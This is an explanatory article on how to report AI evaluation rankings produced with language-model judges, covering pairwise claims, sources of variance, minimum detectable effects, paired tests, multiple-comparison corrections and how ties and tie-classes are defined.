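# Reporting the results of AI evaluations with several judges: ties, unstable ranks and when to withhold an ordering

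## What does a ranking of AI models claim?

A ranking of AI models orders candidates, which are language models or systems built on them, by how well they did on a shared set of tasks. Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a number, or code that must pass a set of tests. Many others, such as writing a business memo, have no single correct answer. For these open-ended tasks, evaluators often have another language model, the judge, grade the candidates' answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, traces the practice to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced a benchmark called MT-Bench and reported that GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

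The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, is a prominent current ranking of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts it five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had 57 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 18 November. Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

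The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, language models do at least part of the grading in five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight. In two of those five, the grader only checks an answer against a known correct one. The grader's judgement matters more in AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks in which judges compare two candidates' submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. For these comparisons, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini model families (a family is one developer's line of models), but only one judge decides any given comparison.

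### From verdicts to scores

A judge receives the prompt, one or two answers and written instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. It can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and pick the better one, often with the option of a tie. Evaluators have three common ways to turn hundreds of these verdicts into one number per candidate.

Single-answer scores are usually summarized by their mean, as in MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part prompts. Means from different judges are not comparable, because judges apply the scale differently. When Ayyagari had four judges grade the same answers from ten candidates, the overall MT-Bench average ranged from 7.64 under Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 under Gemini 2.5 Pro.

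The simplest score based on comparisons is a win rate against a fixed baseline. A judge compares each candidate's answers with those of one reference model, and a tie counts as half a win. A candidate with 240 wins, 40 ties and 220 losses on 500 prompts has a win rate of (240 + 20) / 500 = 52%. Two benchmarks that appear often in this literature, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), use this method with an old version of GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge never sees two candidates side by side, so a ranking that puts a candidate with a 52% win rate above one with 49% isn't based on a direct comparison of the two.

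The Bradley-Terry model needs no baseline. It takes comparisons between any candidates, gives each candidate *i* a positive strength $s_i$, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A candidate of strength 3 should beat one of strength 2 in 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% of comparisons. The evaluator's software searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, and the ranking sorts candidates by strength. Many publishers convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance of winning depends on the gap in points. AA-Briefcase uses a variant of Bradley-Terry that also estimates how reliable each judge is. On its presentation scale, Gemini 4 Neon leads with 1771 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1726. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point lead means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)), or about 56%.

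A Bradley-Terry model assumes that each candidate has a single strength, so if its fitted order puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. But a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on most prompts, and the model will still put the three in some order.

The choice of ranking method can decide which model comes first. Suppose a judge gives candidate A scores of 9, 6 and 6 on three prompts, and candidate B scores of 5, 7 and 7. A has the higher mean (7.0 against 6.3), but B scores higher on two of the three prompts. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes how Daynauth, Tang, Mars and colleagues applied four rating methods to the same human votes and got different rankings. The original form of Elo, which updates ratings after each game, depended heavily on its settings. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, and Chatbot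 Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, switched to it in December 2023. The researchers found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons; a new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was.

### The claims inside an ordering

A ranking that gives every candidate its own position, with no ties, is a strict ordering. It looks like one statement per candidate ("Neon is third"), but a position only has meaning relative to the other candidates. To be third is to be worse than two particular models and better than all the rest. So the real content of a strict ordering is a set of pairwise claims, one for each pair of candidates. Each of K candidates pairs with K − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the total is

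$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

A strict ranking contains one claim for each pair of models, that one is better than the other. Ranking three models therefore involves 3 claims, and ranking ten involves 45. Claude Fable 5.2's page lists it as first of 74 models, and a strict ranking of 74 models contains 2,701 claims.

Some of these claims are much harder to support than others. In a list of ten, the claim that the first candidate beats the tenth is usually safe. The nine claims about neighbours are less secure, and readers care about them most because they decide who is first and who is second. Neon's one-point lead over Carbon is one such claim. The published scores are whole numbers, so if they are rounded in the ordinary way, the difference between the two computed scores could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. The published score of Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting rose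 from 58 on 27 October to 59 on 17 November, possibly because Artificial Analysis moved the index from version 5.0 to 5.0.1. The model itself had not changed, yet its score shifted by as much as the gap between third place and the next model down.

Counting pairs also gives a way to measure how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Take four models. One judge ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. There are six pairs. The judges agree on five and disagree on one (B and C), so

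$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1. With no ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ) / 2, which is often easier to interpret. Ayyagari found a tau of 0.64 between the Arena-Hard rankings produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that about 8 of the 45 pairs changed order when the judge changed. Some long answers in that experiment were cut off by a length limit, which may have added to the disagreement. Tau also treats all pairs alike. Swapping first and second place lowers it by the same amount as swapping ninth and tenth, so two rankings can have a high tau and different winners.

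### Four sources of uncertainty

Why might a pairwise claim fail if someone ran the evaluation again? There are four main reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A benchmark's few dozen or few hundred tasks are a sample of those its designers might have written, and a different sample would have suited some models better. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has only 70 research tasks but carries 15% of the Intelligence Index. A model that solves five more of them gains about one index point, which is Neon's entire lead over Carbon.

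Most models also give a somewhat different answer each time they receive the same prompt, and sometimes one attempt succeeds where another fails, so evaluators repeat the test. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and plots the mean plus or minus one standard error. Repeats get expensive when a task takes an agent half an hour. The Intelligence Index uses five attempts per task in two of its evaluations, three attempts in three others, and one attempt in the remaining four, including AA-Briefcase.

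The judge's verdicts vary too, even on identical answers. Ayyagari set the judges' temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and ran each judge ten times on the same material. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between any two runs, a percentage called its flip rate.

Finally, a ranking can depend on the choice of judge, because another judge might consistently prefer a different style of answer. The eight reversed pairs above come mostly from this kind of difference rather than from random variation in a judge's verdicts.

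A simple formula shows what a longer test does about each of these. Suppose one judge compares two candidates on *n* prompts, with *m* answers per candidate to each prompt and *r* verdicts on each answer. If the random parts are independent, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{verdict}}}{nmr} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

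where each $\sigma$ is the size of the variation from that source. More prompts shrink the first three terms, since every new prompt brings a fresh answer and a fresh verdict with it. Rerunning the judge on old answers shrinks only the verdict term. Nothing in the formula divides the judge term, because a judge with a steady leaning towards one candidate has it on prompt 5,000 as much as on prompt 5. Only more judges can reduce it, and only if their leanings differ.

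Suppose, for illustration, that the four values of $\sigma$ are 50, 30, 20 and 2 percentage points, with one answer and one verdict per prompt. On 500 prompts the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points. Quadrupling the test to 2,000 prompts lowers it only to 2.4 points, whereas it would halve if the judge term were zero. Adding more prompts can never bring it below 2 points. The standard error determines the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap that a test of a given size would reliably detect.

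With a single judge, the choice of prompts seems to contribute most to the uncertainty in a ranking. Ayyagari simulated repeated evaluations by redrawing prompts and judge runs from the collected data, and called two neighbouring models indistinguishable if their order held in fewer than 95% of the simulations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable. Redrawing only the prompts also gave 6, while redrawing only the judge's runs gave 3, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left the ranking about as uncertain. Ayyagari generated each candidate's answer only once, so the experiment leaves out variation in the answers, and the full uncertainty is presumably somewhat larger.

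When the judge can vary too, judges can account for most of the variance in scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divides the variance of benchmark scores into parts for prompts, repeated answers and judges' general harshness or leniency. On MT-Bench, prompts are the largest source of variance between individual observations, and adding distinct prompts always lowers the total variance. But in the default set-up, judges account for more than 94% of the variance in the final score, as one would expect if averaging over prompts removes most of the other variance. This figure describes variance in scores, not uncertainty about order. If a judge marks every candidate two points lower, every score changes but the order stays the same. The order can change only if the judge is harsher on some candidates than on others.

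### Wrong orderings and unsettled ones

A ranking can fail in two ways that readers cannot tell apart from the list alone. In the first, the data cannot settle the order. On AlpacaEval 2, Ayyagari measured win rates of 0.396 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 0.393 for its older Llama 3.3 70B. The gap equals between two and three prompts out of 805, and in ten identical runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Maverick came out ahead six times and behind four times. A list that places Maverick directly above Llama 3.3 might well be correct, but the data do not establish that order, nor do they show that the two models are equal. A publisher can collect more prompts or list both models in a tie-class, a group of candidates with no order among them.

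Other orderings are wrong in ways that a margin of error would not reveal. In February 2025 Hugging Face, which hosts a large public leaderboard of open models, found that its software had been rejecting correct answers to a mathematics benchmark because of their formatting. According to the AI Research Center's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, and the average result on that benchmark rose by 4.66 percentage points. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although the models themselves had not changed. The scorer was a program rather than a language model, but a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing would distort a ranking in the same way.

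What a publisher should do next depends on whether the problem is noise or a faulty scorer. Permissioned claims, which are published only if they meet conditions fixed beforehand, are a good defence against reading an order into noise, but they protect against a faulty scorer only if one of the conditions tests the scorer. A longer test is the natural response to an unsettled order, but it would have made Hugging Face's problem worse. The software would have kept rejecting correct answers to the new questions, and the margins of error would have narrowed around the wrong scores.

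## How small a difference can an evaluation detect?

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) depends on how many prompts an evaluation has and how much the gap between two candidates varies from prompt to prompt. Readers can use it to check a published ordering quickly, because a new set of prompts could easily reverse a gap far below the MDE. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) ran this kind of check on two public leaderboards. On one, 11 of 40 pairs of models failed, and on the other, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten did.

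### From spread to MDE

When candidates A and B answer the same N prompts, each prompt gives a paired difference, which is A's score minus B's. The measured gap is the average of these paired differences. Its standard error is SD / √N, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences.

If the candidates were equal, the measured gap would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero in about 95% of evaluations. The usual test calls a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it gives a false alarm in about 5% of evaluations where the candidates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the candidates were equal, and a gap of 1.96 standard errors has a p-value of 0.05.

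Now suppose that A really is better. Measured gaps scatter around the true one, half above it and half below, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. For 80% of measured gaps to pass, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding the two numbers gives

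$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \frac{SD}{\sqrt{N}} = 2.80 \times \frac{SD}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Solving for N gives the number of prompts required to detect a chosen gap:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80 \times SD}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

Because of the square root, halving the MDE takes four times as many prompts.

Kotawala works through an example with two models that answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly. Their results have a correlation of 0.30, which means that they tend, fairly weakly, to succeed on the same questions. A score that is either 1 or 0 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, so the variance of the paired difference is

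$$SD^2 = 0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.60 \times 0.40 - 2 \times 0.30 \times \sqrt{0.2275 \times 0.24} \approx 0.327$$

In terms of questions, only the first model succeeds on 19% of them and only the second on 14%, while the two get the same result on the other 67%. The SD is 0.572, and detecting the five-point gap takes

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.572}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}028$$

questions (without rounding the inputs). An evaluation with 500 prompts and the same spread has an MDE of 2.80 × 0.572 / √500, or about 7.2 points. It would miss a true five-point gap about half the time.

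*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gets a similar order of magnitude from different assumptions. Detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions with continuous scores, which vary less than right-or-wrong ones. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

The same formula works for judged answers. When a judge grades each answer separately, the paired difference is one grade minus the other. When the judge compares two answers directly, each verdict is already a paired difference. The earlier candidate had 240 wins, 40 ties and 220 losses, a win rate of 52%. Its verdicts have an SD of 0.48, so the MDE on 500 prompts is 6 percentage points. A test of this size could therefore reliably distinguish the candidate from the baseline only if its true win rate were at least about 56%. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 52% would take about 4,500 prompts.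 Neither figure accounts for the judge's bias, which more prompts cannot reduce.

### Why pairing helps

If two models answer different questions, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the variances of the two scores. Using the same questions for both models reduces this by twice the covariance of their scores, which is usually positive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free". In Kotawala's example, a paired test needs 1,028 questions, while an unpaired test would need 1,468 per model.

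The saving is often larger with real models. Across the 40 pairs on the first leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes paired data.)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much smaller a gap an evaluation can detect if it also averages several answers to each question. The programming test HumanEval has only 164 questions. For typical models with about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the answers by question lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps this much because, for most pairs of models Wang studied, randomness in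 their answers contributed more to the variance of the gap than the choice of questions did.

In a similar example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero instead, even though this removes the randomness with less computation. At temperature zero, a model that would have succeeded on a question 60% of the time always succeeds, and one that would have succeeded 40% of the time always fails. This makes the differences between questions larger, and averaging repeated answers cannot remove those differences. In one of Miller's examples, the change triples the smallest achievable variance.

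Pairing is also why readers should not judge an ordering by whether two models' separate confidence intervals overlap. In Kotawala's example, with 1,028 questions, the 95% intervals run from about 62.1% to 67.9% for the better model and from 57.0% to 63.0% for the other. The intervals overlap, but the paired test gives a p-value of 0.005.

The overlap rule would be too strict even without pairing. Two 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 times the *sum* of their standard errors. For independent scores, a 5% test of the difference requires a gap of only 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is always smaller. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap although the difference has a p-value of 0.03. The simulations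 in *Contrasting Diversity Values* suggest that checking whether 84% intervals overlap roughly matches a 5% test of independent samples. No fixed width works for paired data, because the right width depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate.

The overlap rule can miss a difference that a paired test detects. *Autorubric* (2026) compares research reports by Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research systems on 65 questions. The two systems' intervals overlap, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's system scores 0.073 higher and the paired test gives a p-value of 0.003. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the gap is 0.039 and the p-value is 0.219. Both judges score Google's system higher, and the second result is too imprecise to contradict the first. The published intervals imply an MDE of about 0.064 with Sonnet and 0.087 with Gemini Flash, so the MDE depends on the judge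 as well as the set of prompts.

### How a calculator can halve the required N

Evaluators often work out the required sample size with a power calculator. Many of these calculators assume unpaired data and measure the gap between two percentages on a transformed scale called Cohen's h. For 65% against 60%, h is about 0.103, and 2.80² / h² gives 736. A user who knows that pairing helps might multiply this by 1 − 0.30 and get 515, which is half the correct answer because the formula includes the variance of only one model's scores, while the difference between two models includes the variance of both.

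Kotawala reports getting 736 from a 1988 textbook formula by Jacob Cohen, from the program G*Power and from the pwr package for R. The Python library statsmodels gave 1,471, which becomes a nearly correct 1,030 after the same adjustment. Functions within one package can follow different conventions, so entering 65% and 60% is a useful test before relying on any of them. With 515 questions, a true five-point gap would reach significance only about half the time. Kotawala does not establish whether published evaluations contain this error.

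### Two leaderboards re-examined

For each pair of models, Kotawala divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number needed to detect the displayed gap. The result is the resolution ratio, *q* = N / N\*. A pair counts as resolved if *q* is at least 1 or, equivalently, if the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors.

The first dataset comes from version 1 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It covers five models with seven or eight billion parameters on four tasks, which makes ten pairs per task and 40 in total. Eleven pairs are unresolved. These are all seven pairs with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps are resolved. The closest pair differs by a single question out of 1,267, and resolving that gap would take about 2.4 million questions.

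Kotawala also tested whether the formula gives the intended power of 80%. For three pairs, Kotawala drew N\* questions at random from the real data 1,000 times and ran the paired test on each draw. The test reached significance in 80% to 83% of the draws.

The second dataset, taken from version 2 of the leaderboard, contains the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs are unresolved. The last column of the table adjusts for related questions within a subject.

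| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation | Required N | Required N, clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
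| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

The size of a gap is a poor guide to how well the data support it. The 1.18-point gap at the top takes 1,697 questions to detect, while the larger gap between ranks 5 and 6 takes more than three times as many. The top two are close variants of one model and mostly succeed on the same questions, which makes a small difference between them easier to detect. One error bar per model can't show this, nor can one MDE for a whole leaderboard. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, publishes an MDE for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of its nine models. These averages range from 0.008 to 0.087. Most publishers report less than this, but an average MDE will be too high for pairs of similar models and too low for dissimilar ones.

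The models on these leaderboards are old by late-2026 standards, and every answer is scored as either right or wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports newer results on harder tasks. It compares nine models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using paired differences on about 160 accounting tasks. After a correction for multiple testing, 34 of the 36 gaps between models are significant. The two exceptions are both between neighbours in the ranking, and one of them is Muse Spark 1.1's 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Three other gaps between neighbours, of 3.7 or 3.8 points, are only narrowly significant. Their corrected p-values correspond to between 2 and 2.6 standard errors, so five of the eight neighbouring pairs would be unresolved by Kotawala's stricter standard. Models two or more places apart are all clearly separated.

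### Many comparisons

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single pair of models. Testing all 45 pairs of ten equally good models at that rate would produce 2.25 false differences on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a gap must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. The MDE becomes 3.23 + 0.84 = 4.07 standard errors, and the required N rises by a factor of (4.07 / 2.80)², or about 2.11. Holm's method also limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%, but it finds at least as many significant gaps. It sorts the p-values, tests the smallest against 5% divided by 40, the next against 5% divided by 39, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *APEX-Accounting* uses, is less strict. It limits the expected share of claims that are false, so a list of 34 significant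 gaps may well contain one or two errors.

A strict ordering is wrong if any one of its claims is false, which is a reason to prefer Bonferroni or Holm when publishing one. Applying the Bonferroni factor raises Kotawala's count of unresolved pairs on the first leaderboard from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro the count stays at four if the correction covers only the nine neighbouring pairs. Correcting for all 45 pairs multiplies the required N by 2.14. By that arithmetic, ranks 5 and 6 become a fifth unresolved pair, because separating them would take about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the benchmark has. The number of comparisons can therefore change whether a pair is resolved, so the publisher should fix it before seeing the p-values. That number should include every pair tested, even if the report discusses only a few.

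When publishers release only average scores, outsiders can correct for multiple comparisons but can't run paired tests, which need per-question results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examined nine models' average scores on MMLU, an older exam with 14,042 questions, using a table in Meta's Llama 3 report. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between models with neighbouring scores were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas treats 3 as an upper bound, because a paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant, but the per-question results were not public.

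### Related questions

The formulas so far treat every prompt as independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. MT-Bench's two-part prompts raise the same issue, because the second part builds on the first.

Miller measured how much this matters on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, and the one that allowed for clustering was 1.34, about three times as large. A simple way to allow for it in planning is to multiply the required N by the design effect,

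$$DE = 1 + (\bar{m} - 1) \times ICC$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average number of questions in a group and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the paired differences within a group are. Large groups make even a tiny ICC costly. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, and for ranks 4 and 5 the ICC is only 0.036, but the design effect is 31.5. A pair that seemed to need 433 questions now needs 13,621. Ranks 5 and 6 also fail, and the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rises from four to six.

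Whether to cluster by subject depends on which subjects the ranking is meant to cover. The 6.61-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 comes largely from particular subjects. A reader who cares only about these 14 subjects in these proportions can treat the gap as well established. Clustering by subject tests whether the order would probably hold on a similar exam covering other subjects, and 14 subjects provide little evidence about that.

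The count of unresolved pairs also depends on how the evaluator groups the questions. When Kotawala split each subject in half, five pairs were unresolved, and when he grouped questions by difficulty, all nine were. Random groups gave four again, as expected. With the original subjects, the count was five or six in 99.9% of simulations that redrew the 14 subjects. The exact figure of six is therefore uncertain, but the correction clearly raises the count.

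Clustering is one of several reasons reported standard errors can be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% smaller than they should be. If so, a required sample size calculated from them would be too small by a factor of roughly three to six.

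### Continuous updating

The 5% false-alarm rate also assumes that the evaluator tests once, at a planned sample size. Checking the result after every few prompts, and stopping when the gap becomes significant, makes a false alarm more likely because each check is another chance for one. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that monitor AI models for changes, an uncorrected test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 67% of unchanged data streams on one dataset and 75% on another. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six tied models and found that standard methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when used once at a planned sample size, and lost their error guarantee only under repeated testing.

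"Anytime-valid" methods let a publisher check the results after every prompt. The one that Kotawala uses works like a series of bets. It counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. If the models are equally good, each of these prompts is a fair coin toss. A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the winner of each toss at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The publisher can therefore track the gambler's total as results come in and announce a difference once it reaches 20 dollars.

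This freedom roughly doubles the data required. Kotawala puts the factor at 2.15 for MMLU-Pro, which leaves five of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved instead of four, and 14 of the 40 pairs on the first leaderboard. A publisher who tests once, at a size chosen in advance, doesn't need the extra data. For a leaderboard that keeps its prompts fixed and only adds new models, the problem is instead the growing number of comparisons. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) addresses both problems by limiting the chance of reporting any false ordering across all pairs and all looks at the data.

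### Significant, but below the MDE

A measured gap between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors passes the usual significance test but is smaller than the MDE. Kotawala's example compares Google's Gemma 7B with Meta's Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, an everyday reasoning benchmark with 10,042 questions. Gemma alone succeeded on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, so Gemma led by 0.46 percentage points. The standard approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049, but the exact version gives 0.054, and a 95% interval from repeatedly resampling the questions includes zero. The required N is 20,255 questions, about twice the number in HellaSwag, so *q* is about one half.

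A resolution ratio below 1 suggests that Gemma's lead is fragile. If the true gap were exactly the measured one, a new test of the same size would reach significance only about half the time. If the gap were 2.80 standard errors, it would do so 80% of the time. Since people use rankings to predict how models will do on untested prompts, it is reasonable to require the higher figure before ranking Gemma first. As Kotawala notes, a ratio below 1 doesn't cancel the p-value. It also doesn't show that the models are equal, and whether to group them as tied is a separate decision. The gap between ranks 8 and 9 in Kotawala's top-ten table is less marginal, with a p-value of 0.008, but its ratio is also slightly below 1.

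One objection to reporting the MDE is that it adds nothing to the p-value. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, criticized calculating a study's power from its own results. If the calculation uses the observed gap, power is a fixed function of the p-value, so a non-significant result always comes with low observed power, and reporting that power adds no information.

Hoenig and Heisey mainly criticized a more harmful habit, citing high power as evidence of no difference. Suppose two studies measure the same non-significant gap, one more precisely than the other. The more precise study has the smaller minimum detectable effect (MDE), so by this reasoning it offers better evidence that there is no difference. But it also has the lower p-value, and so offers stronger evidence that there *is* one. They also give an example in which a study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect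 of 4, found no significant effect, and still had a 95% confidence interval that included 4. A publisher that finds no significant gap with an MDE of 3 points therefore cannot conclude that the true gap is below 3 points. That claim needs a confidence interval or an equivalence test.

Kotawala accepts the mathematical point that, for a single pair, *q* contains no information that the p-value lacks. One defence, from Replication Index, is that many useful statistics are transformations of one another. David McKenzie gives a better one in *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. The MDE is 2.80 times the standard error and does not depend on the observed gap. In simulations of a study with 80% power, power calculated from the observed effect varied widely from sample to sample and averaged only 30% in the runs that missed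 significance. The calculated MDE stayed close to its true value whether or not the study found an effect.

This justifies publishing the MDE, but only partly justifies using it as a threshold. Comparing the observed gap with the MDE brings the observed gap back into the calculation and amounts to a significance test at p ≤ 0.005 instead of 0.05. That standard is legitimate, but the publisher should describe it as a stricter significance test. The name "minimum detectable effect" also obscures the fact that a candidate whose true lead equals the MDE will show a measured lead above it only half the time. To pass the stricter test 80% of the time, a candidate needs a true lead of 2.80 + 0.84 = 3.64 standard errors, which is 9.3 points instead of 7.2 on the 500 prompts of the earlier example.

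A less disputed use of the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is to warn against reading too much into small estimates. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how judges' verdicts change with the wording of their instructions, compares each estimated effect with the smallest effect detectable with its data. For judgements of relevance, 13 of 24 estimates were below that minimum. These small estimates are weak evidence that wording does not matter, because a larger effect could have gone undetected.

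The strongest argument for a threshold above 1.96 is that barely significant gaps tend to be exaggerated. When the true gap is small compared with the standard error, the measured gap reaches significance only if chance makes it much larger than the true one. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. It is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power, about 1.4 at 50% and about 2.5 at 17%. At very low power, a significant result may even point in the wrong direction. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that both problems also occur in comparisons of language-processing models, and that they get worse with smaller test sets, smaller true gaps and less agreement between the models.

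On HellaSwag, a gap had to be about 0.46 points to reach significance. If Gemma's true lead is 0.2 points, any significant result in its favour had to overstate that lead by more than a factor of two. The exaggeration ratio depends on the true lead, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect must come from outside the study, and for a newly released model there may be little to go on. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman now sees these calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice. The calculations explain why a narrow win probably looks bigger than it is, but they cannot provide a corrected figure for Gemma's lead.

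## When are models tied, and how are tie-classes formed?

The HellaSwag data did not reliably show that Gemma 7B is ahead of Llama 3 8B, or that the two are equal. Many leaderboards would list such a pair as tied, but people use that word for three different findings. A judge may return "tie" as its verdict on a single prompt. All the verdicts together may fail to establish an order between two candidates, which leaves the pair unresolved. Or a test may show that two candidates are equivalent, meaning that any true gap between them is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest gap that the publisher considers too small to matter.

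None of these findings implies another. If a candidate beats a rival on 100 prompts, ties on 400 and loses on none, it ties on 80% of prompts but is still clearly better. If it wins on 26 prompts and loses on 24, it never ties, and which of the two is better is unresolved mainly because there are only 50 prompts.

### Tie verdicts

Verdicts without a winner are common. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses human votes on pairs of answers. Of these votes, 18.7% are ties and another 17.0% are "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how a draw in an Elo-type system moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. This makes sense if a draw is evidence that the two models are similarly strong, but a draw on a prompt that almost any model could answer is poor evidence of that.

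Whether a tie verdict is right depends on the answers and on the judge's instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs in which one answer was plain and the other carried source labels, citation markers or similar decoration. Three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) compared the answers under five prompts, ranging from a simple request for a preference to a strict "tie-required" prompt used as a stress test.

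Some of the pairs had identical content, so a tie was the correct verdict. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer. Stricter prompts largely replaced this preference with ties. A tie was also reasonable for another 100 pairs, in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific. At least one human annotator called 96% of these a tie, and the judges returned ties at about the same rate under two of the stricter prompts.

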